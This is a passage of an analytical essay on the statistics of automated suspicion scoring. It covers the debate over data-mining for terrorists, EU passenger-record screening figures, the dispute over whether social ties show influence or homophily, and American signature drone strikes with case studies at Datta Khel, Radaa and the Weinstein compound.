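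Taipale replied that real systems screen in stages, each passing a smaller group on to closer examination. If a second test were just as accurate and its mistakes were independent of those of the first, about 300 innocent people and 2,994 terrorists would remain, a precision of 91%. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would remove nobody. The benefit of a second stage therefore depends on finding new evidence for it, and Taipale acknowledged that research on real detection systems was still necessary.

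He also answered the objection that there are too few attacks to learn from. Terrorists may first commit identity theft, set up front businesses, move money or buy weapons, and these activities are common enough to supply examples. Teams of experts can also play the part of attackers, drawing on intelligence and on training material from jihadist websites. Examples of identity theft can train a program to detect identity thieves, but most of those thieves presumably want money, and the program would not learn from these examples which of them are planning an attack.

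Taipale replied to the marketing comparison that a search can be useful even if it selects most people wrongly. If 2.5% of the whole population would respond to an advertisement and 5% of a selected group would, a company that advertises only to that group halves its cost per response. Similarly, a modest improvement over chance may help an agency decide where to send its officers. He wanted the results to be used only to guide further investigation, never as proof of guilt.

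Harper (2007), in *Written Questions for Jim Harper*, said that his objections already assumed investigative use only, and accused Taipale of tacitly assuming knowledge that an agency would not have. The agency would need to know where terrorists are to start with a group in which they are unusually common, and which positives are true to follow links from "true positives".

The second criticism is only partly right, because investigators can sometimes confirm a suspicion before following the suspect's links. AT&T's fraud team did so within a day. Confirming a suspicion of terrorism may take months or never happen, and Harper expected that if the agency followed links from unconfirmed suspects instead, almost everyone would eventually become a suspect.

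Taipale and Harper disagreed less about the use of known suspects than they seemed to. In one of Taipale's examples, a computer searches all frequent-flyer accounts for those that several people share, then keeps the ones connected to a suspected terrorist, such as by a phone number. The first two steps cover everybody, but the last depends on a suspect somebody has already identified. Harper took Taipale's reliance on strong links between group members as a concession that following links was what worked.

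Neither side had good evidence from practice. At the hearing, Senator Arlen Specter cited a Jordanian man whom US border officers had turned away in 2003, partly because of a screening system. Officials said his hand was found eighteen months later, cuffed to the steering wheel of a car bomb in Baghdad. Harper pointed out that it was unclear whether any pattern or score had singled him out. A senior official had said that the border officer doubted the man would respect the terms of his visa. The man may also not have volunteered for the bombing, since he was handcuffed to the wheel. One success also doesn't show how many harmless travellers the same system stopped.

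### The National Research Council's verdict

A committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, studied the question. Its report, *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), concludes that the automated identification of terrorists is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. The committee found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated existing programs, and wanted agencies to test each program before deploying it and regularly afterwards.

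The National Research Council's committee expected machine learning to work well in airport baggage inspection, where passengers often pack forbidden items and an officer can open the bag to check the result. Inspectors can also open a random sample of the bags that the machine passed, to measure its miss rate. But the committee knew of no dataset in which people were correctly labelled as terrorists and non-terrorists.

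Without such labels, a program can only look for anomalies, and ordinary people produce them constantly by travelling to new places, withdrawing unusual amounts of money and phoning people they have never phoned before. Adding more kinds of data makes this worse, as it did for Pollanen's imaginary border agency. The committee expected this kind of search to bring minimal benefits unless investigators had training examples or a known person or event to start from. The committee was certain that data mining would help when they had a known starting point.

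The committee's conclusion is stronger than the false-alarm arithmetic alone would support. An agency can estimate how many of its flags are wrong by investigating a sample of them, though this is expensive. It is much harder to find out how many terrorists the system missed.

### European air passengers

The European Union has run a staged search of this sort on a very large scale. Airlines must send national authorities passenger name records, the data from travellers' bookings. A computer compares them with police databases and sets of behavioural criteria, and staff review the matches before passing any on. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* quotes the rule that staff must review every match individually by non-automated means.

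A database match suggests that the police are already looking for a passenger, or for an object the passenger is using. Like AT&T's matching of calling circles, this is mostly a question of identity, and an officer can often settle it by looking at a passport. A match against behavioural criteria suggests that an unknown passenger travels like a smuggler or a terrorist, which is a question of conduct or intent.

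The Court of Justice of the European Union allowed the system to continue in 2022 but restricted it, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). For example, member states may process data from flights within the EU only when there is a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, reports in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that the judges cited a European Commission finding that five out of six people flagged by automated analysis were wrongly identified. That implies a precision of about 17% before review, but the figure does not separate database matches from behavioural ones.

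Newer figures come from two German parliamentary papers in which the government answers questions from the opposition party Die Linke, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). Both count repeated matches for the same passenger and flight as one case.

| Germany | 2024 | 2025 |
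|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers may count several times) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from behavioural patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases forwarded after staff review, both types | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Forwarded because of a wanted object | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Passengers found and confirmed as the person sought | 10,426 | 12,819 |
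| Of these, sought for arrest | 1,525 | 1,556 |

Staff forwarded 41% of all cases in 2025. The government doesn't say how many of these came from patterns, but there were so few pattern cases that staff must have forwarded between 39.5% and 41.4% of database cases. If the reviewers were right, this is the precision of the database matches before review, more than twice the Commission's 17%. The two figures may not be comparable, since the Commission's covers both types of match and the German one counts cases rather than people.

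Precision after review is harder to calculate because the government has not evaluated what happened in the 76,204 cases about wanted objects, probably mostly lost or stolen travel documents. Subtracting them leaves 24,202 cases. In 12,819 of these, or 53%, officers found the passenger and confirmed a match with the person sought. If all the pattern cases were among the 24,202, subtracting them too raises the figure to 65%. Both percentages assume that the government counted the object cases in the same way as the total. They may also be too low, because some passengers book a flight and never board it.

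Staged review therefore seems to work for database matches. The second and third stages add new evidence, first from a closer comparison of records and then from meeting the traveller in person. Reviewers also seem to have time for a real check, unlike in the hurried reviews of Lavender's target lists. The German unit has 100 posts, and if all its staff did nothing but review matches, each would have about 11 a day. They also have other duties, so the true workload per reviewer is probably higher.

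But a correct match shows only that the passenger is the person on the list. In 2025 police wanted 5,408 of the confirmed passengers for a targeted check and 2,549 for observation or a covert check, and such people may be innocent.

The pattern searches come closer to what TIA was meant to do. In 2025 they produced a case for about one passenger in 38,000, or 0.0026%. The ACM committee had considered a false-positive rate of 0.1% unachievable, but the German patterns stayed far below that even if every case was a false alarm. So searching millions of people for a rare target need not produce a very large number of alarms. An agency can always reduce alarms by narrowing its criteria, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for, and the government gives no estimate of how many these patterns miss.

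Nobody can calculate their precision from the published figures either, because all 4,615 cases could have been forwarded, or none, and the list of measures taken covers only people whom the police were already seeking. Human review may also add less here, since a reviewer can confirm that a booking fits the pattern without learning whether the passenger has done anything wrong. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that the Court requires member states to give reviewers clear and objective criteria for verifying matches.

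In October 2025 Germany had 83 patterns in use: 53 for the Federal Police, 27 for customs and three for the Federal Criminal Police Office. Most were therefore probably aimed at border offences and smuggling rather than terrorism, though the government does not publish their content. Smuggling is common enough to provide examples, and a customs officer can check a match by searching the passenger's luggage. The government could easily publish the results of those searches, which would show how well at least some behavioural patterns work.

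## Do friends change each other? The dispute over social ties as evidence

AT&T ranked new accounts by how much fraud surrounded them, and Jensen's simulated system averaged each person's score with those of their contacts. Both methods depend on connected people being alike, which they usually are. Finding out why they are alike is much harder, and the answer affects what a tie can prove about a person. The best-known argument about the cause concerned body weight.

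### The obesity study

*The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (Christakis and Fowler, 2007) used records from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed people from a Massachusetts town since 1948. To avoid losing touch with participants, the study's staff had recorded the names of their relatives and at least one close friend. Christakis and Fowler built a network of 12,067 people from these names. Doctors had weighed and measured them at up to seven examinations between 1971 and 2003.

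Obese people clustered in this network. Christakis and Fowler compared it with networks that had the same ties but in which who was obese had been shuffled at random. In the real network, an obese person's direct contacts were about 45% more likely to be obese than in the shuffled ones. The difference was about 20% for contacts of contacts and 10% at three steps, and it disappeared at four.

Christakis and Fowler considered three explanations. People may choose friends who resemble them (homophily), friends may share surroundings that make both of them gain weight, or one friend's weight gain may influence the other's. To isolate influence, they fitted a regression that predicted whether a person was obese at one examination from the person's age, sex, education and obesity at the previous examination, and from whether the friend was obese at each of the two examinations. Including the friend's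 earlier weight was meant to remove the effect of homophily, so that the friend's current weight would measure influence.

| Who became obese | Increase in the person's chance of becoming obese | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A mutual friend | 171% | 59% to 326% |
| A friend the person had named | 57% | 6% to 123% |
| Someone who had named the person, but not the reverse | 13% | −28% to 68% |
| A sibling | 40% | 21% to 60% |
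| A spouse | 37% | 7% to 73% |
| An immediate neighbour | no effect found | |

They also argued against shared surroundings as the explanation. If a new fast-food restaurant had made both friends gain weight, it should not matter which of them had named the other, but the named friend seemed to affect the namer much more than the other way around. Friends who lived hundreds of miles apart also resembled each other as closely as friends who lived nearby.

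### Acne, headaches and height

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied standard methods for detecting social network effects to traits that friends are unlikely to pass on. They analysed between 4,300 and 5,400 adolescents from an American survey who had named a friend also in the data. An adolescent's odds of having acne problems were 1.62 times as high if a friend had them, and the equivalent figure for headaches was 1.47. Each additional 10 centimetres in a friend's height was associated with nearly 2 additional centimetres in the adolescent's own. After Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for the adolescents' surroundings, all three effects shrank and lost statistical significance.

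In *Social Contagion Theory* (2011), a later defence of their work, Christakis and Fowler reply that the acne and headache results were never significant at the usual 5% level. They are right, since both intervals are consistent with no effect. They add that the adolescents reported their own symptoms, so a friend's complaints might encourage a person to complain too. Their reply is weaker on height, where the interval, from 0.15 to 0.26, is far from zero. They suggest that friends might share habits that affect growth, or that people with tall friends might exaggerate their own height. Both are possible, but it seems more likely that friends tend to come from similar families and grow at similar ages.

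The test shows that a method of this kind can indicate influence where there is probably little or none, though it doesn't prove that obesity fails to spread. A positive result therefore needs other support, and Christakis and Fowler relied heavily on the direction of friendship for it.

Lyons (2010), in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, points out that the directional differences could be due to chance, since the confidence interval around the 57% estimate includes 13% and the interval around the 13% estimate includes 57%. A second result has the same problem. In *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks*, a reply to another paper by Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, Fowler and Christakis (2008) analysed the adolescent survey and found a coefficient of 0.033 for the weight of a named friend and 0.002 for the weight of someone who had named the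 person. They took this as confirmation, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.014, so if the two are roughly independent, a gap this large would appear by chance more than one time in ten.

Even a real difference would not settle the matter, because people can be more like the friends they name than like the people who name them. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines a student called Pat who has had to give up running because of an injury. Pat names Lee as a friend because Lee is the only other injured runner Pat knows. Lee goes to a support group full of injured runners and names Lou, who has exactly the same injury. Lee is therefore more like Lou than like Pat. When two people name each other, each is the other's best match, so they will probably be the most alike. Christakis and Fowler found this same order of mutual friends,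 then named friends, then namers, and it can arise without any influence.

Lyons also interprets the evidence on distance differently. If friends who rarely meet are as alike as friends who live next door, that is evidence that shared surroundings don't explain the similarity, but it is also what we would expect if they were alike from the start.

### How a hidden trait imitates influence

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that the problem is not limited to one regression. They start with the question parents ask about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him. Or they might have become friends through a love of rollercoasters, and the same taste for thrills makes both of them jump. Or the bridge might be falling down with both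 of them on it.

Their argument uses a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. Suppose nobody has recorded who has a taste for thrills. The graph then has these arrows:

1. Joey's taste for thrills affects whether Joey jumps.
2. Joey's taste for thrills affects whether he and Ian become friends.
3. Ian's taste for thrills affects whether he and Joey become friends.
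4. Ian's taste for thrills affects whether Ian jumps.

There may also be an arrow from Joey's jump to Ian's, representing influence, and the researcher wants to know whether there is. Even without influence, Joey's jump is evidence that Joey likes thrills. Since he and Ian are friends, it is also evidence that Ian likes thrills and will therefore jump.

The friendship connects the two men's tastes. One person's taste gives no information about the other's when people are paired at random, but it does among friends, because the friendship depended on both people's tastes. Statisticians call a common effect of two causes a collider, and selecting cases by a collider creates an association between its causes. Studying only friends makes this selection from the start. Shalizi and McFowland (2016) borrow a colleague's description of a social network as "a machine for *creating* selection bias"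 in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*.

A friend's behaviour can double our estimate of the chance that someone will do the same, even when friends don't influence each other. Suppose half of all people are thrill-seekers, who have a 40% chance of jumping in any given year, and nobody else ever jumps. People befriend only their own kind, and nobody influences anybody. If we know nothing about Ian, his chance of jumping this year is 20%. If his friend Joey has jumped, Ian must be a thrill-seeker, and his chance is 40%.

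We can apply the obesity study's control by looking only at pairs of friends in which neither man jumped last year. Ian's chance of jumping this year is then 40% if Joey jumps and about 7% if Joey does not. A regression would show strong influence where there is none, because controlling for one year's behaviour only partly controls for a lasting trait.

Shalizi and Thomas proved that if an unrecorded trait affects both the ties and the behaviour, observational data cannot in general separate influence from homophily, however many people the researcher studies. Recording earlier behaviour does not help, and neither does assuming that all the variables are linearly related. The researcher has to measure the parts of the trait that affect either ties or behaviour, or make strong assumptions about the mathematical form of the process.

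They also simulated the test of direction. Each of 400 people had a hidden trait that affected both whom they knew and how some behaviour grew, and each named one friend, tending to choose acquaintances with a middling value of the trait. Nobody influenced anybody, yet in 4,010 of 5,000 runs a regression gave the named friend's behaviour a negative coefficient. The difference between the two directions of friendship had the same sign in about 77% of runs, when a sound test would give about half. The simulation did not reproduce the obesity result, because the false influence was usually negative, but it did produce a difference between directions from homophily alone, which Christakis and Fowler had assumed could not happen.

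### How imitation makes a fixed trait look like a cause

Shalizi and Thomas's second result receives less attention, but it may be more important for suspicion scoring. They simulated people of two fixed types who mostly befriended their own type. Everyone began with one of two opinions, assigned by coin toss, so type and opinion were unrelated. At each step the computer picked one person, who almost always copied a randomly chosen neighbour's opinion and very occasionally took the opposite one.

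After 3,000 steps, one opinion had become associated with one type, although neither type had any leaning towards either opinion. This happened because people had copied their neighbours, who were mostly of their own type. A regression of opinion on type gave a statistically significant association in one direction and, later in the same run, another in the opposite direction. In a network where ties formed regardless of type, the associations were much smaller.

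Suppose support for an armed group spreads in this way through a valley where two clans live mostly apart. One clan may come to support the group largely because of who happened to copy whom. An analyst who finds that clan membership predicts support may conclude that something about the clan inclines its members to violence, and give membership a weight in a score. The weight would be correct for that valley at that time. In the next valley the other clan might support the group, and a few years later the pattern might reverse in the first valley too.

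### Replies, experiments and newer methods

Christakis and Fowler did not claim that their models were free of bias. They objected to the suggestion that only experiments can teach us about causes, and argued that what matters is whether researchers' assumptions are explicit and reasonable. They cited an analysis by VanderWeele, who calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the results away. VanderWeele found the effects for obesity and quitting smoking reasonably robust, those for happiness and loneliness less so, and those for acne, headaches and height easy to explain away.

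Christakis and Fowler also cite simulations by Iwashyna and colleagues in which people chose friends by an unrecorded trait related to the outcome. A regression like the one Christakis and Fowler use still detected influence when it was present and rarely indicated it when it was absent. They argue that the simulation by Shalizi and Thomas needs unusual conditions, in which influential people differ systematically from others in the hidden trait and the trait affects behaviour differently at different levels.

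This is a reasonable defence of the claim that friends probably influence each other's obesity. The simulations gave different results because their designers made different assumptions about how people choose friends and how the trait acts, and the Framingham data are not enough to determine which assumptions are correct. Anyone applying the same regression to another behaviour would have to repeat the sensitivity analysis.

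Some researchers have tried to remove homophily by matching. Shalizi and Thomas describe a 2009 study by Aral and colleagues of how an online service spread among users of an instant messaging system. The study compared users whose contacts had adopted the service with users who were similar on 46 recorded characteristics but whose contacts had not. This removes the part of homophily that the 46 characteristics capture, but the effect of any unrecorded trait still counts as influence. Elwert and Christakis instead used a third person who is just as similar but can no longer have an influence, such as an ex-wife. The association with the ex-wife measures homophily, and any excess for the current wife is probably influence.

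Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides at random who is exposed. Christakis and Fowler report that people influenced one another online in a randomised trial on Facebook with 61 million participants, and that cooperative behaviour in a laboratory game spread up to three degrees of separation. These results show that influence exists in those settings. A security agency cannot randomly assign people to know a militant, so it has to rely on observation.

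The newest statistical methods try to infer the hidden trait from the network itself. If people befriend others like themselves, the network should break into clusters, and a person's position among the clusters should reveal the trait. Shalizi and McFowland proved that controlling for this inferred position can give a correct estimate of influence when the network is large. They assume that ties do not change over the period studied, that the network forms according to one of two well-understood models, and that anything else affecting behaviour is unrelated to a person's position. They say researchers must justify the assumptions about behaviour from knowledge of the particular setting.

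Um (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence*, extended the idea to several networks at once and allowed for uncertainty about the inferred positions. The paper applied the method to secondary-school teachers who ask one another for advice. *Estimating Peer Influence in Multilayer Networks* (2026) uses a different method to study smoking among school pupils. As an outside influence on a pupil's peer, it uses smoking by the parents of the peer's friends in other school years. The pupil has no direct tie to those friends, so their parents' smoking should matter to the pupil only if influence passes from the friends to the peer and then to the pupil.

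Hayes and Levin (2026), in *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing*, correct for errors in the recorded ties by replacing each tie with an estimate of how likely the two people were to be connected, given their positions in the network. They prove that in large networks of a certain kind, this gives the same estimate of influence as the true ties would. The method needs only a single, imperfect record of a network, but they say it probably can't handle surveys that limit how many friends each person may name. The Framingham staff usually recorded only one friend per person, so the method probably can't settle the original dispute.

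In a large, dense network of the kind Hayes and Levin describe, the average behaviour of a person's actual contacts is close to the average behaviour of the people that person was likely to know. Scoring someone by their contacts is then nearly the same as scoring them by the community they live in.

### What a tie is worth as evidence about a suspect

An agency that only wants to know whom to look at first can ignore most of this dispute. Christakis and Fowler note that if all we know about a person is that a friend's friend's friend has some trait, we can guess better than chance whether the person has it, whatever the reason. If members of an armed group often phone each other, phoning a member is evidence of membership, whether the group recruited its members' friends or the members met after joining.

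Some social ties are much stronger evidence than others. In the Framingham data, people tied to an obese person were about 45% more likely to be obese themselves. The same proportional increase for something that affects one person in 1,000 would make the chance 1.45 in 1,000. Ties to militants may be much more informative, depending on how many innocent people have them.

The cause of the similarity starts to matter when the agency claims that somebody did something. Ogburn observes that people with social ties tend to live near each other, work together and follow the same news. A call to a known member may therefore come from a cousin, a colleague or a customer, and only its content or circumstances can show participation. The cause also matters for prevention. Shalizi and Thomas point out that restraining Joey will keep Ian off the bridge only if Joey influences him. Similarly, detaining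 a man to stop his cousins from joining an armed group will work only if he would have drawn them in, and may do nothing if they were all responding to the same war.

The predictive value of a social tie, like that of frequent phone changes, differs from place to place, because people form ties for different reasons. Suppose that in a city, one person in 1,000 is hostile, and 40% of hostile people and 1% of innocent people have phoned a certain known member. The likelihood ratio is 40, and a caller has about a 3.8% chance of being hostile. Now suppose the other figures are the same in a small town, but the known member runs the only pharmacy and 20% of innocent people have phoned him. The ratio is then 2, and a caller has a 0.2% chance of being hostile. A score with weights fitted in the city would overstate a caller's chance of being hostile in the town by a factor of about 19.

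Matching could reduce this error. An agency could compare a member's contacts with people of the same age, district and occupation who have never contacted a member, and see how much more often the contacts turn out to be hostile. The difference would measure what the contact adds to what the agency already knew. Systems that score contacts, such as police gang lists and the Lavender system in Gaza, would need such a comparison.

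### When investigators find cases by following contacts

Investigators often find new suspects among the contacts of old ones, which can make contacts look more informative than they are. In another invented region, the agency already knows 50 members of a hostile group. Among the other 1,000,000 inhabitants, 1,000 are hostile. Of these, 300 have phoned one of the 50, and so have 9,990 (1%) of the innocent inhabitants. The true likelihood ratio is 30, and a person who has phoned a known member has a 2.9% chance of being hostile.

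The agency then finds 200 of the 1,000 hostile people. Tips from the public and chance arrests, which don't rely on phone records, lead to 50 of them. Officers find the other 150 by checking the contacts of known members.

| How the agency found them | Hostile people found | Had phoned a known member | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips and chance arrests | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Following contacts | 150 | 150 | 100% |
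| All new cases | 200 | 165 | 82.5% |

If the agency uses all 200 cases to measure how informative a phone contact is, it will calculate a likelihood ratio of 82.5 and conclude that a contact has a 7.6% chance of being hostile, more than two and a half times the true figure. It will also believe that a search of contacts misses 17.5% of hostile people, but it actually misses 70%. These estimates are wrong even if all 200 people really are hostile, because the agency has measured a trait on cases that officers found by looking for that trait, as with the phone-changers in the first invented region.

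The remedy is to record how each case came to light and to measure the trait only in cases that were not found through contacts. In this example, the 50 tips and chance arrests give the correct share of 30%. With so few cases, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere between about 19% and 44%, but that range still excludes 82.5%. This works only if the tips and arrests are independent of contacts. Neighbours may be more likely to report a man who is often seen with a known member, which would bias the tips too.

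The trait also becomes less informative as the list of known members grows. The original 50 members had about 200 innocent contacts each. If the 200 new members have as many, and few of these overlap, about 5% of innocent inhabitants have now phoned a known member. Even if every hostile person still at large had done so too, the likelihood ratio would be only about 20, down from the 30 the agency started with. An agency that keeps using its old weight will become more confident about people who have phoned a member, even though such calls are now weaker evidence.

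Finally, people found through one another are not independent evidence. Ogburn gives a formula for the effective sample size, the number of unconnected people who would provide as much information as a connected sample. Suppose an agency studies the phone habits of 100 captured fighters from ten cells of ten, and habits have a correlation of 0.5 within a cell and none between cells. The effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18. Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, tested several influential papers based on the Framingham data for this kind of dependence. They concluded that some of the decades of research using those data, on heart disease and on peer influence, may report associations that are not real. An agency that treats its 100 fighters as 100 independent observations will be too sure of any pattern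 it finds in them.

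## Drone strikes on unidentified people in Pakistan, Yemen and Afghanistan

From 2008, American drone operators killed unidentified people for behaving like militants. Officials call this a signature strike, after the "signature", or pattern of activity, that analysts associate with terrorism. In a personality strike, operators target a specific person they have identified.

A personality strike depends first on the target's identity, and analysts usually have a file on the target to support the decision. In a signature strike, they infer membership or intent from behaviour, often filmed from several kilometres up. A drone strike usually kills the person who could best confirm whether the inference was right, whereas AT&T's investigators could telephone a suspect and find out within a day.

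### How the practice began

The political scientist Micah Zenko writes in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the Bush administration stopped requiring operators in Pakistan to confirm a suspected leader's identity in early 2008. Operators could attack a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run if they judged the risk to civilians low. That summer the administration relaxed the standard again. One official described the new test as whether a strike seemed reasonable.

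President Obama reportedly learned only after authorising drone strikes that some of them were signature strikes. The CIA's deputy director explained that the agency could see military-age men associated with terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama objected, but he let the practice continue in Pakistan and allowed it in Yemen in April 2012. In public, his officials spoke only of strikes on specific individuals.

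Zenko calls an attack in Yemen in November 2002 the first signature strike. The CIA was hunting Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, and an analyst recognised his voice on a satellite phone call from a car. The missile killed him and five other people in the car whose identities the CIA hadn't known. An official said the women in the group had taken a separate vehicle and that the agency would not have fired otherwise. It therefore seems more accurate to call this a strike on an identified man whose companions the CIA judged by their sex and their association with him.

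The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller estimates that signature strikes made up the vast majority of American drone attacks. The abstract of his study, posted on the law blog Opinio Juris as *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were more senior figures.

### The reported signatures

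The government has never published its list of signatures. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects the examples that officials, most of them anonymous, gave to reporters. Several of them could also describe innocent people:

| Reported signature | Innocent people who could look the same |
|---|---|
| A convoy like those of leaders on the run | A wedding procession |
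| A large group of armed men | A tribal meeting with armed police present |
| Armed men driving towards the Afghan border | Men travelling home with the rifles they usually carry |
| Travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound | Relatives, tradesmen, or anyone delivering food |
| Consorting with known militants | Neighbours and elders who have to deal with whoever controls the area |
| Being a man aged 20 to 40 | Every other man of that age |

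The last entry came from Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, who may have meant it as criticism. Other reported signatures were much stronger evidence, such as unknown people assembling a car bomb in a compound, which innocent people almost never do. The reported list includes both behaviour with a very high likelihood ratio and traits with a ratio close to 1.

Officials also told reporters that they relied on days of surveillance and other sources. The rules for Yemen were reportedly stricter, requiring clear signs of an al-Qaeda leader or a plot against Americans. Even so, some experts thought a number of strikes there had hit local militants. The NSA also tested a way to find al-Qaeda couriers from patterns in their phone records.

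### Which signatures Heller considers lawful

Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, examined the legality of signature strikes because scholars had paid almost no attention to it. In a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he counted at least fourteen signatures. He said that for a strike to be lawful, the signature must be enough to make someone a lawful target, and the evidence must be good enough to conclude that this person displayed it.

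The summary covers six of the signatures:

| Signature | Heller's view | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Lawful | Merely being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Lawful | A mainly civilian compound is a target only while it has a military use |
| Being a military-age male in an area of terrorist activity | Never lawful | Fails the evidence requirement |
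| Consorting with known militants | Never lawful | Fails the evidence requirement |
| Armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls | Never lawful | Fails the evidence requirement |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | Depends on the facts | Guiding fighters or supplying ammunition in combat qualifies, but recruitment, finance, food and lodging do not |

The three unlawful signatures fail because the traits they rely on are weak evidence that someone is a fighter, even when a drone crew can easily confirm them, as with being a man of military age. The law also requires a yes-or-no decision, although evidence comes in degrees. Someone who spends time with militants is more likely than a stranger to be one, but the laws of war presume that people are civilians, and a somewhat higher probability does not overturn that presumption.

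Heller noted that there is no international standard for how certain an attacker must be. Analysts may need long surveillance, with intercepted calls and human sources, to confirm that somebody belongs to an armed group. But signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants, who seldom justify that effort, and they happened in places where the United States was unlikely to have such sources. Analysts therefore relied most on resemblance to militants where they were least able to confirm membership.

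### The meeting at Datta Khel, March 2011

On 17 March 2011, missiles from an American drone hit a gathering of men sitting outdoors in two large circles at Datta Khel in North Waziristan, Pakistan. According to Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), a research group's reconstruction of the strike, the meeting was in its second day and drones must have observed it on the first.

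Associated Press' *New light on Pakistani drone war's death toll* reports that, according to American officials, the group was heavily armed, some of its members had connections to al-Qaeda, and all of them had behaved like militants linked to it.

The men were holding a jirga, a traditional assembly, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. Villagers and Pakistani officials told the Associated Press that the strike killed four Taliban fighters and 38 civilians and tribal police. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, reports that Pakistan's military commander in the area said the army had known about the meeting for ten days. It also reports that various sources have named 33 of the dead and described them as civilians.

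Each suspicious feature has an ordinary explanation. Jirgas bring many men together, and members of a government-run armed police force attended this one. A local farmer said the Taliban were there because they controlled the area and any decision would need their approval. A few militants would therefore attend almost any important meeting in the district, so their presence was very weak evidence that the other men were militants. The officials may have been right about some of the people but wrong to conclude the same about all of them.

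The death toll is still disputed. American officials put it at about half the villagers' figure, but the farmer said there were 42 caskets at the funeral and supplied the names. Taliban sources said 26 people died, 12 of them Taliban members, which would still mean that most of the dead were not Taliban. Airwars also mentions a report that an American official called the attack retaliation for Pakistan's imprisonment of a CIA contractor. If that is true, mistaken inference was not the only cause.

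### The wedding convoy near Radaa, December 2013

In May 2013 Obama announced stricter standards. Before a strike, the United States had to have "near-certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. The target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

Seven months later, a drone fired four missiles at a convoy of 11 vehicles near Radaa in Yemen. Human Rights Watch's *A Wedding That Became a Funeral* (2014) found that the attack killed at least 12 men and wounded at least 15 other people. Officials told reporters that the strike targeted a specific man, Shawqi al-Badani, a wanted member of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, and that he escaped wounded. There were 50 to 60 people in the convoy.

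The United States has not released the video. From the air, the operators would probably have seen a line of cars and pickup trucks on an isolated mountain road, carrying almost exclusively men, many with assault rifles. The vehicles had stopped halfway. American officials said all the dead were militants.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the convoy was taking a bride to the groom's village, and that some, if not all, of the dead were civilians. The convoy was mostly male because Yemeni weddings are segregated by sex. Men in tribal areas commonly travel with rifles and fire them in celebration at weddings. The convoy had stopped because one car had a flat tyre.

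This investigation's researchers could not safely visit the site and relied heavily on relatives of the dead, who had reasons to deny any link to al-Qaeda. Three Yemeni officials said that militants had joined the procession, and some witnesses told a journalist that another wanted man had been in the truck that the first missile hit. Three or four men jumped out of that truck before the impact. It is quite possible that one vehicle carried militants and the rest carried wedding guests.

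The official position is harder to reconcile with what happened afterwards. Two days after the strike, the provincial governor and a general apologised, called the killings a mistake and gave the families about $159,000 and 101 Kalashnikov rifles, a traditional gesture of apology. Where rifles are a customary gift, carrying one is weak evidence of belonging to al-Qaeda. PBS's *U.S. drone strike may have killed up to a dozen civilians* (2014) reports that the United States investigated the strike twice but refused to publish the details.

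### The compound with two hostages, January 2015

In January 2015, after much longer observation than in the previous case, the United States struck an al-Qaeda compound in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan and killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The government said in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Deaths of Warren Weinstein* (2015) that it had had no reason to believe either man was there.

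A White House spokesman said that analysts had watched the compound for hundreds of hours, almost continuously in the final days, and had concluded with near certainty that an al-Qaeda leader used it and that an attack would not hit civilians. The emptywheel blog post *Brennan's Addiction to Signature Strikes Killed Weinstein* quotes a *Washington Post* report that the CIA counted four occupants just before the strike. Afterwards people removed six bodies from the rubble.

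The first conclusion seems to have been right, and a compound used by al-Qaeda is among the signatures that Heller accepts. Obama said an initial assessment had found the operation fully consistent with the government's guidelines. The second was wrong because a prisoner who never goes outside cannot be seen from above. A building with hidden hostages looks much like one without them, so hundreds more hours of the same surveillance would hardly have changed the estimated probability that hostages were inside.

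Foreign hostages also have governments that look for them. If the strike had instead killed two unknown local prisoners, it is unclear whether anyone outside the CIA would have learned of the mistake.

### A counting rule that hides mistakes

In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Heller's blog post *Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) quotes the report and counterterrorism officials' argument that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or found with a senior al-Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good".

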